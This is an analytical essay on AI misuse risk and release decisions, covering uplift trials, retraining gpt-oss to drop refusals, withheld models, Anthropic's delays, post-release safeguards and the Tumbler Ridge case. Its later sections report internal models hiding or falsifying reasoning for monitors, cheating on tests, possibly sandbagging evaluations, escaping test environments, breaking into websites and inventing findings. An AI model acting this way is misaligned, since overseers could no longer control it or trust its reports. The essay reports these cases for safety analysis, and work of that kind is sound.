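The sixth step is easy to skip, but it has proved important. The low rating for software flaws depended on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. That assumption was reasonable in February 2024, but it needs rechecking now that OpenAI has classed Astra as Critical for hacking.

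By design, the method covers only risks that somebody has thought of, and it does not weigh them against the benefits of a release or the downsides of holding a model back.

### Uplift on paper

The fourth step requires evidence. The most direct way to get it is to give some people a model and others only the internet, then compare their results. The best-known trials concern biological weapons.

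*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, RAND, 2024) describes an experiment in which 12 teams of three researchers played attackers. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, and experts in biology and security scored its feasibility from 1 to 9. The teams with a model averaged 3.30 and the others 3.52. If the models had made no difference, chance would still produce a gap that large about 64% of the time. None of the plans reached the part of the scale labelled satisfactory.

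One of the two models refused many of the questions, so the trial partly measured its safeguards. That is fair when assessing a hosted product, but the result is weak evidence about a model whose users can remove the refusals. The make-up of the teams seemed to matter more than the AI. An extra team of people skilled at jailbreaking wrote the highest-scoring plan, though fewer experts judged it. The team's score came mainly from careful reading rather than from the model.

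OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score, on a ten-point scale, by 0.88 for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with 100 people the trial could detect only very large effects. The trial also does not show that experts gain more than students, because OpenAI gave only the experts a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions.

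Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned against treating either study as conclusive. Both are also now out of date, since they tested models from 2023.

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reported a much larger difference. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of steps. People with only the internet averaged 25%, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards averaged 63%, each give or take 13 points. Those given a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 42%.

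Anthropic calculated that Opus 4 had multiplied the score by 2.53. The company had decided beforehand that a ratio up to 2.8 would mean acceptable risk and that a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant added risk. Opus 4 was under the lower limit, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the danger. Partly for that reason, it released the model with its stricter AI Safety Level 3 protections. The company described this step as "precautionary and provisional" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*).

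The caution was justified, because the trial was too small to show whether the model was above or below the limits. If the true averages lay at opposite ends of those 13-point margins, the ratio could have been as low as 50 ÷ 38, or 1.3, or as high as 76 ÷ 12, or 6.3.

A score on a list of steps also doesn't measure the chance that a plan would succeed. Every participant made at least one critical error, so none of the plans would have worked, with or without Claude. But the plans written with Claude Opus 4 contained substantially fewer such errors, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). That is a reason to worry about the next model, even if this one didn't lead to any more workable plans.

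Few companies had published anything comparable. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed a trial only for Anthropic. OpenAI's entry was "None", presumably because its 2024 study was of a much older model.

### Uplift in the laboratory

A good plan is of little use to someone who can't carry it out, and much laboratory skill comes only from practice. Anthropic ran a laboratory study with eight people in 2024 and saw no uplift, though everyone did surprisingly well at the fairly basic tasks. It then helped sponsor a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers.

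*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports what was then the largest trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that represented steps in producing a virus. They were randomly assigned either to a group that could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off, or to a group that had only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

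Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the data fit a wide range of effects, from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The trial showed some signs of a modest benefit. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So a large effect on novices is unlikely, at least for the models of that summer, but a doubling is still possible.

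The results were lower than almost everyone had expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and a panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%.

Novices gained far more on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Those with access to several language models were 4.16 times as accurate (range 2.63 to 6.87) as those with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so that comparison may favor the novices.

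Ten people answered most of the problem sets and another 47 did the programming tasks, so the result is based on fewer people than readers might assume from the number of questions. Still, even the low end of the range is a large effect. The language models often did better alone than when a novice was using them, which suggests that the novices were not getting all the help available. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

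The usual explanation for the gap between the two trials is that a chatbot cannot teach manual skill. Hong and colleagues found some support for this, since both of their groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the transcripts of the laboratory trial and found that the models had also often given wrong advice, and that models from 2026 were more accurate. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, the trial's reassuring result may already be out of date, because developers can correct a model's errors much faster than novices can learn manual skills.

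### The worst case for gpt-oss

Open-weight models need a harsher test, because an attacker can retrain the model before using it. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its staff retrained them as an attacker might. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an adversary with skilled engineers, specialised data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

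OpenAI's researchers first trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate close to zero with no loss of ability. They then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology, using a web browser and expert data, and another to be good at hacking, using puzzles from security competitions.

They compared the results with two baselines. The first was o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High threshold. The retrained gpt-oss scored lower than o3 on hacking and on all of OpenAI's own biology tests except one, where it scored one point higher. The second was the best open-weight models of the time, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Gpt-oss was generally more capable than these at biology, but often by a small margin.

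OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, even after this training. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add slightly to the biological capability that was already freely available, and OpenAI released the models.

This was a much better test than asking the finished model dangerous questions and counting its refusals, though it fell a little short of a worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools were simple, so a real attacker might get more out of the model. But they also did not retrain the rival models, so the rivals' scores understate what an attacker could get from them, which makes gpt-oss look riskier by comparison than it was.

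The test could only estimate what a skilled team could do with gpt-oss in the summer of 2025, but people can still download the model, and methods for retraining models keep improving. Wallace and colleagues also warned developers not to judge open releases by marginal risk alone.

### Completed hacking tasks

Tests of hacking ability mostly count the tasks a model completes, without a human attacker or a comparison group. In 2025, Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss and o3 on simulated networks, and neither model completed an attack without hints. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Quo Vadis?* (2026), the institute found that advanced models could explore a simulated corporate network, exploit its flaws, gain greater privileges and take extensive control of it. The networks in the two studies differed,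 so the results do not give a rate of progress, but they are still evidence that models have improved.

A completed attack shows what a model can do, but how much the model adds depends on who is using it. A beginner's chance of taking over a network alone is close to zero, so the model accounts for nearly all of a beginner's success. A professional might have succeeded anyway. Wallace and colleagues expected that a security professional could solve all their simulated networks, so the model may add very little to that person's chance of success.

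The professional can instead use the model to make more attempts. Someone who can already break into one network a week learns nothing from a model with the same skill, but can use it to attack 20 networks at once. Wallace and colleagues expected most catastrophic harm from hacking to come from advanced attackers who use AI to carry out more attacks. A trial that measured only the success rate of each attack would show no uplift.

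### Attempts, attackers and benefits

Nobody knows how many people will try to misuse a model. Mouton and colleagues cite a database of terrorism that records 36 attacks with biological weapons in 50 years, out of nearly 210,000 attacks of all kinds, with a median death toll of zero. Suppose that attempts continue at that rate and that a model raises the chance of a mass-casualty attack from 0.1% to 0.2%. It then adds

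36 × 0.001 = 0.036

successes in 50 years. If a success would kill a million people, that is 36,000 expected deaths. A small uplift can therefore matter a great deal, but the figure is only as good as the guesses behind it. A model that persuaded ten times as many people to try would add far more than this, and no uplift trial measures that.

The volunteers in these trials also differ from real attackers. Hong and colleagues did not let participants study outside their sessions, whereas a determined attacker could work on the problem for years. Most recent trials recruit novices, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more, because they ask better questions and can tell when an answer is wrong. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) warns that a model may underperform if it detects that it is in an uplift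 trial, so a low score may understate what it can do.

Good trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues ran their trial for eight weeks and published the results six months after it ended. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first warning that it might be Critical. A company on that schedule has to rely on automated tests and trials of older models.

Companies measure benefits much less carefully than risks. They could use the same formula, with patients or scientists in place of criminals, but they seldom publish such trials beside their safety tests. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory. If so, the obstacle that held back the novices also limits what a release can do for medicine, and a company should account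 for it when estimating benefits as well as harm.

One trial can measure both the added risk of a release and its benefit. One of the tasks in Hong and colleagues' trial was growing cells, which is also routine in medical research. The people with AI managed it about six days sooner than those without it.

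## What has happened when companies held a capability back?

A company that keeps a risky capability to itself, or to users it has vetted, often only delays wider access, so it matters what people do during the delay. Companies have held back enough capabilities since 2011 to give some idea of whether people use that time.

### Google's face search

In 2011 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, told a technology conference that the company had built software that could identify strangers from a photograph but had decided not to launch it. He said that, as far as he knew, it was the only technology Google had built and then stopped after looking at it.

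Google kept milder uses of face recognition, such as in its photo service, which groups pictures of the same face within one person's collection but does not search other people's pictures for a match. Facebook also held back a face recognition tool. In *Your Face Belongs to Us* (2023), the journalist Kashmir Hill describes a 2017 prototype, a phone strapped to the brim of a hat, that spoke the names of the people in front of it.

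Smaller companies were less cautious. In 2017, about six years after Google decided to hold back face search, Clearview's founders were pitching their own version. A Polish site called PimEyes began offering one to the public at about the same time. Congress passed no law on face recognition in those years, and people kept posting the photographs that Clearview would later copy. In 2020 Google demanded that Clearview stop taking faces from YouTube, but Clearview already had about three billion pictures.

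Google's decision to hold back face search still limited who could use it. When John Catsimatidis identified his daughter's date in 2018, he was one of a small circle of people Clearview had given its app. If Google had launched its own version in 2011, anyone with a phone might have been able to identify a stranger on a train.

### GPT-2

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it worried that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others, and automate spam and phishing. It published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

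OpenAI did more in the nine months it held back the full GPT-2 model than Google had done in six years. It shared the larger versions with four outside research groups and built a program to detect GPT-2's writing. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) describes the results. Readers in a Cornell study gave the full model's texts an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest version, so the last increase in size added little credibility. The detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda for their cause. OpenAI also monitored online forums and found some discussion of misuse, but no strong evidence that anyone had carried it out.

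Others were copying GPT-2 while OpenAI held back the full version. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had replicated the full version and would publish it. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others, because he had come to think that undercutting a laboratory's first attempt at caution would make it harder for any laboratory to hold back something truly dangerous later. His copy also performed worse than the original. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published their own copy, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 in computing to make. By then OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

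OpenAI released the full model 11 weeks after the Brown students published theirs. The absence of misuse doesn't show that the staged release worked, because GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing. Its text drifted off topic after a few paragraphs, and propagandists could already write their own. But OpenAI gave up little by waiting, because it had no product to sell, and the delay allowed time for measurements that nobody could have made before a February launch.

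### Voice Engine

In March 2024, OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, a program that could clone a voice from 15 seconds of audio. OpenAI had developed it in late 2022 and was already using it for the stock voices in ChatGPT, but it limited cloning to a small group of partners because of the risk of impersonation, especially in an election year.

The uses claimed to be best came from those partners and included reading aloud to children, translating videos in the speaker's own voice, and giving speech to people who cannot talk. Doctors in Rhode Island used an old recording from a school project to restore the voice of a young woman who had lost fluent speech to a brain tumour. Partners had to get the speaker's consent and tell listeners the voice was artificial, and they could not let their own users clone voices.

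TechCrunch reported in March 2025 that Voice Engine was still in its limited preview. In 2026 OpenAI still reserved custom voices for approved business customers, who must supply a recording of the speaker giving consent.

OpenAI hoped that banks would use the time to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. In July 2025 Sam Altman told a Federal Reserve conference that he was terrified that some still accepted it. Sixteen months of warning had evidently not been enough for those banks, though others may have changed their practice.

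The larger problem was that voice cloning was already on sale. ElevenLabs had opened its cloning tool to the public in January 2023, 14 months before OpenAI's preview. A fraudster whom OpenAI turned away could use that tool instead, and so could Allen Braude, who did. Withholding Voice Engine therefore prevented little fraud and did patients little harm. Keeping cloning out of ChatGPT may have mattered more, because hundreds of millions of people would have come across it there without looking for it.

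### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had stronger grounds for restricting Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected that other developers, including some less committed to safe use, would soon have models with the same abilities. It restricted the model to give defenders a head start, although companies usually cite that forecast as a reason to release a model.

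Anthropic called the arrangement Project Glasswing. The launch partners, which included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in widely shared software. Anthropic also gave access to over 40 other organisations and promised up to $100 million in free use. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, published on the day of the announcement, the independent software developer Willison (2026) said the restriction sounded necessary.

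Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May, or over 220 a day. On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations that could meet its security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until someone repairs it and they install the repair. At launch, Anthropic's researchers wrote that over 99% of the flaws they had found were still unpatched, and in May the company reported that checking, disclosing and patching had become the bottleneck. How much a head start helps therefore depends on how fast flaws are repaired. Suppose defenders have a list of 10,000 flaws and 150 days before attackers get an equally good model. Repairing 60 a day would leave 1,000 flaws open at the end of that period, while repairing 20 a day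 would leave 7,000.

The actual interval was about 150 days, counting to 3 September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it had rated Critical for hacking. That date only roughly marks when a rival caught up. OpenAI kept Astra's most dangerous abilities from ordinary users, so attackers may have had to wait longer.

Anthropic's own general release came sooner, in June, while partners were still working through the flaws. It released Fable 5, a version of the model with safeguards against misuse. The restriction therefore seems to have lasted until Anthropic had safeguards it trusted, not until the software was safe. That is defensible if the safeguards keep attackers from the withheld abilities, but if they don't, the public release ended the head start after two months.

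### Biology for approved users

OpenAI also limited access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery that it introduced in April 2026. Organisations in the United States had to apply for approval to use it, and OpenAI considered whether their research was legitimate and whether they could keep the model secure. Early customers included the drug makers Amgen and Moderna.

The restriction on GPT-Rosalind differs from Project Glasswing because its users have no flaws to repair. A browser maker that finds a flaw can protect everyone who installs its update, but a drug company using GPT-Rosalind doesn't make a biological attack harder. The restriction therefore has no natural end, and OpenAI would need another reason to lift it, such as safeguards that can distinguish a vaccine project from a weapons project.

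Vetting organisations instead of individuals makes sense for biological misuse. People with some training in biology may gain more from a model than beginners do, so a test of the user's competence would admit some of the most dangerous users. An employer can at least supervise its staff. But this approach excludes capable researchers who have no approved employer, or who work in countries where OpenAI does not offer the model.

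### Two models that nobody outside could use

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) disclosed a model that the company called Model 2. Anthropic had no plans to release it, but its staff used it "heavily" for coding, work by AI agents and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*.

Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but the size of the gap depended on the test. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary, that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general capability index, or about a month of ordinary progress. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview.

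Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of these. Mowshowitz thought the model might be highly specialised for internal work, but also that Anthropic might consider it too dangerous to release or fear that releasing it would speed up its rivals. The test scores fit the specialisation explanation quite well but don't rule out the other two.

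Whatever the reason, Anthropic was still benefiting from the model. An analyst who goes by ChrisGPT told Axios that if Anthropic kept going internally while the other leading companies slowed down, it would probably be the first to build AI that matches people at most tasks. Mythos Preview had raised a milder version of the same worry, since Anthropic used that model heavily for its own coding while most customers had no access. Holding back a capability that speeds up AI research makes outsiders safer from misuse, but it also widens the company's lead over them.

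OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of the model's own conduct, not because of what users might do with it. Most methods that companies use against misuse do little to control such a model. Even thorough vetting of a hospital's security team, for example, does not stop a model from taking actions that nobody asked for. The danger also starts as soon as the company's own staff start using the model.

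### Anthropic's three delays

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei described three separate measures at Anthropic in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Press reports soon conflated them.

| What Anthropic held back | Amodei's reason | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | To improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment | January 2027 at the earliest, after starting in November |
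| General release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers were below the standard that more capable models require | When the classifiers have improved; no date |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls | No date, and it may already have ended |

Amodei put the delay to pretraining at six weeks or more. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph on the delay.

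Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quoted Amodei on the other two measures but applied the six-week delay to the public release. Nolan correctly reported that Anthropic had pushed back training, but also called this a pause in the release of its next model. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, led with the general release, while ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) led with the training. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, distinguished between training and release.

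Confusing the pause in general release with the delay in training the next model matters because only the pause deals directly with misuse by customers. The training delay does nothing about models that Anthropic has already trained. A reader who thinks the release is six weeks late will also expect it in January, but Amodei tied it to the quality of the classifiers. That condition is better than a date, which arrives whether or not the problem is solved, but Anthropic sets the standard and decides when it has met it.

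Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is three months, the delay uses up half of it. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) expects the company to eventually have a lead of less than a month, which a six-week delay would use up entirely.

Readers of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was real. One, Archimedes, suggested that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Nothing Amodei published rules this out. Another reader, Roger Dearnaley, answered that Anthropic was making other sacrifices at the same time. According to Nolan, it had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100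 others, including several senior leaders. These moves are better evidence of restraint than the delay, because a company does not reassign its model builders indefinitely just to fill a gap in the schedule.

The suspicion could be fairly easy to settle. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture what it calls "employee-like access". If that access includes the training schedule from before the decision, the evaluators could check whether the company had intended to start in November.

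### Models that staff think may never be safe to release

A week before Amodei's essay, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. The report's sources were more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

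Their main concern was control. Mills's sources described internal models that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the monitors. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because a model rewarded for passing tests can learn to cheat on them. Several employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

More than two dozen anonymous sources is a lot for a news story, but they are a small fraction of the people who work at these companies. People who are worried also have more reason to call a reporter than others do. But some of what the sources described matches what the companies have published. For instance, OpenAI's own tests had shown that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when asked to.

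One proposal in these debates was to stop public releases and keep the best models for internal use. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills this would not be enough: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

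Events in 2026 support Anthropic's reply. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in July had not been released. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during testing and hacked real websites in three incidents, and Anthropic noticed only when the events at OpenAI led it to review its records. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". It was also less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in its earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests could no longer measure improvements.

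The companies have since tightened their internal controls. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had built a system to block a model's attempts to escape its test environment, and had cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. In April, it had also begun moving about 150 product engineers to security work. A company that keeps a dangerous model for internal use needs measures like these even if it never sells access.

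### Is it just publicity?

A long-standing complaint about withheld models is that calling a model "too dangerous to release" is good advertising. Several researchers made this complaint about GPT-2 in 2019, when newspapers reported the danger and mostly ignored the model's limits. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, has some sympathy with people who say the same of Anthropic. He points out that Anthropic described Mythos Preview as too dangerous for the public and then released Fable two months later.

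The two statements are compatible if Fable's safeguards work, because the model Anthropic had called too dangerous lacked them. The evidence of danger was also much better than in 2019. OpenAI had mostly guessed at what people might do with GPT-2, whereas Mythos Preview had found flaws that software makers could check for themselves. Those flaws were real, even though Anthropic certainly got publicity from the restriction.

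A company can also give a sincere warning and profit from it. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that the leading companies may honestly want to slow down, but argues that slowing down would benefit them anyway, because models have improved faster than anyone has adapted to them and the companies would gain time to catch up. If he is right, a delay is weak evidence of good motives. It can still reduce risk, since a flaw that Microsoft repairs is fixed whatever Anthropic's reasons for finding it.

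### Who gains from restricted access?

Restricting access to a capability favours the organisations that get it. Project Glasswing began with some of the richest technology companies, and a small security firm outside the programme had to compete with firms that could use a better tool. Anthropic can justify this advantage well for partners that write operating systems and browsers, because their repairs protect billions of people who will never use Mythos Preview. It is harder to justify for a partner that mainly sells security services and wins customers with what the model finds. Extending the programme to about 150 more organisations reduced this problem, but Anthropic still decided which organisations got access.

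The complaint about power is harder to answer when a company keeps a capability entirely to itself. An Anthropic mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis in November with an unreleased version of Claude. Everyone can read the proof, but mathematicians elsewhere could not use the model that helped find it. Such secrecy matters more when the internal model helps build the next one, because its results then also stay inside the company.

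According to CA23, this is close to Anthropic's actual plan. The company would race to build the most capable AI it can control, pause to use its lead for safety research, and then build far more powerful systems. CA23 infers this from the company's behaviour, and Anthropic does not describe its strategy in those terms. CA23 also gives reasons in favour of the plan, including that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

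In his essay, Amodei answers a related criticism, that a company this worried should stop altogether. He believes AI can be built safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes the essay but thinks the steps are much too small. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that setting a good example is worth little if the example falls far short of what is needed.

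If Lifland is right about the years, a six-week delay can't ensure safety by itself. It can still give a company time for smaller improvements, such as securing a server or improving a classifier, which is what Anthropic said it wanted the time for.

### When does a delay help?

A delay can also fail. Companies have held back capabilities that others already offered or would later offer, and these cases differ more in how people used the delay than in how long it lasted.

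| Capability | When others offered something comparable | What people did with the time |
|---|---|---|
| Google's face search | About six years later | Very little that protected anyone from Clearview |
| GPT-2 | About six months later | Studies of misuse and a detector |
| Voice Engine | 14 months before the preview | Trials with partners; warnings that some banks ignored |
| Mythos Preview | Roughly five months later | Over 10,000 serious flaws found in the first weeks, many still awaiting repair |

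Holding a capability back is most useful when it gives time to somebody who can remove the weakness. Google had by far the longest interval but achieved the least with it, because declining to offer face search was not enough to protect people from it. That would have taken a law, or websites that were much harder to copy pictures from. Project Glasswing had a few months, but its partners owned the software at risk and could start repairing it the same day.

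By this standard, the pause in Anthropic's general releases is promising, because Anthropic itself can improve the classifiers. It could show that it used the time well by publishing how many harmful requests the classifiers missed in November, how many they miss when the next model comes out, and how many honest users they block by mistake.

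## What does a company owe after release?

A developer can test its misuse classifiers before launch, but it finds out what they miss only when customers start using the product. Its responsibility for foreseeable misuse therefore continues after release. It should watch for misuse, enforce its rules, warn people in danger, report serious incidents (which some laws now require), fix the product, and withdraw it if the fix fails. How much of this it can do depends mainly on whether it hosts the model.

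| Duty | With a hosted model | With open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Watch for misuse | Scan requests and outputs, and read flagged conversations | Follow forums and news for misuse that somebody else has noticed |
| Enforce the rules | Refuse a request, limit an account or close it | Sue over the licence, if it can identify the user |
| Warn people at risk | Tell a likely victim or the police about a particular user | Warn the public about a general danger |
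| Report incidents | Reconstruct what happened from its own logs | Pass on what victims and researchers find |
| Repair | Change the product for everyone, as xAI did with Grok's image editing | Publish a safer version, which people may ignore |
| Withdraw | Switch the model off | Delete its own download page and ask other sites to do the same |

Once a company has published a model's weights, it has no duty to read logs it doesn't have. But it gave up those logs by choosing to publish, so it should weigh that loss before release and require stronger evidence of safety than it would for a hosted launch. Losing the logs also has a benefit, because the company can't read what people write to a model on their own laptops, misinterpret it and report them to the police.

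### How the safeguards fit together

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes a typical arrangement for a hosted product. The usage policy forbids threats and weapons development, among other things. Automated systems look for violations using tools that include misuse classifiers, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known illegal material. When a system flags an account, trained staff read the conversation in context and decide whether to dismiss the alert, investigate further or ban the user. The user can appeal a ban, which can extend to their other accounts. OpenAI refers a small number of cases to the police.

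Each measure makes up for a weakness in another. A classifier may flag a crime novelist as a criminal, so a person has to check its results, but no staff could read hundreds of millions of conversations without a classifier to narrow them down. A ban achieves little if the user can open a new account the same day. Identity checks make that harder, but they shut out honest people who lack the right documents and require everyone else to trust the company with their names. Determined users sometimes get past all of these measures.

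### Threat reports

Several AI companies publish reports on the misuse they catch, partly so that others can look out for the same people. The best known is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, from November 2025. Anthropic had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and traced it to a group it was highly confident worked for the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. Over ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

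Outside security researchers complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check their own networks for the same attackers. Some also doubted that the attack was as autonomous as Anthropic claimed, since the group relied mostly on ordinary hacking tools and failed against most of its targets. Anthropic reported that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have obtained login details that did not work. The day after publication, the company corrected its description of the attack's speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several a second.

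The missing traces are the more serious fault, because without them a security team elsewhere could do little with the report, whatever share of the work Claude did. Still, Anthropic warned the organisations it knew about, which it could do only because it had logs. If the group had used an open-weight model on its own computers, the developer would probably have learned of the attack through news reports.

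OpenAI's February 2026 report described romance scams as well as state-linked campaigns, according to NTD's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026). In one case, someone associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user had also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI inferred from the logs of these requests a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent.

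Both companies wrote about misuse that they had caught and chosen to publish. Readers can't tell from such reports how much the companies missed.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenarios involving gun violence. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities. According to Mother Jones (2026), company leaders decided the case did not meet OpenAI's threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police.

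On 10 February 2026 the user, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and herself. After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the company's position in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. The previous June, reviewers had not seen credible and imminent planning. OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, so that it could refer a user who had not mentioned a target, a method and a time. Under the new criteria, it would have referred the account. O'Leary also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

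According to the letter, work on the new criteria had begun "several months" earlier, so it started before the shooting. If OpenAI was already using them by then, reviewing the accounts it had banned in 2025 might have caught this one. O'Leary mentioned no such review. The minister, Evan Solomon, soon asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year, as Osman (2026) reported on 5 March in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. That seems sensible whenever a company lowers its threshold, since a person who worried its staff may still be dangerous months later.

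In April, Sam Altman wrote to the town of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". A few days later, OpenAI published its statement on community safety. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* pointed out that the statement did not mention Tumbler Ridge.

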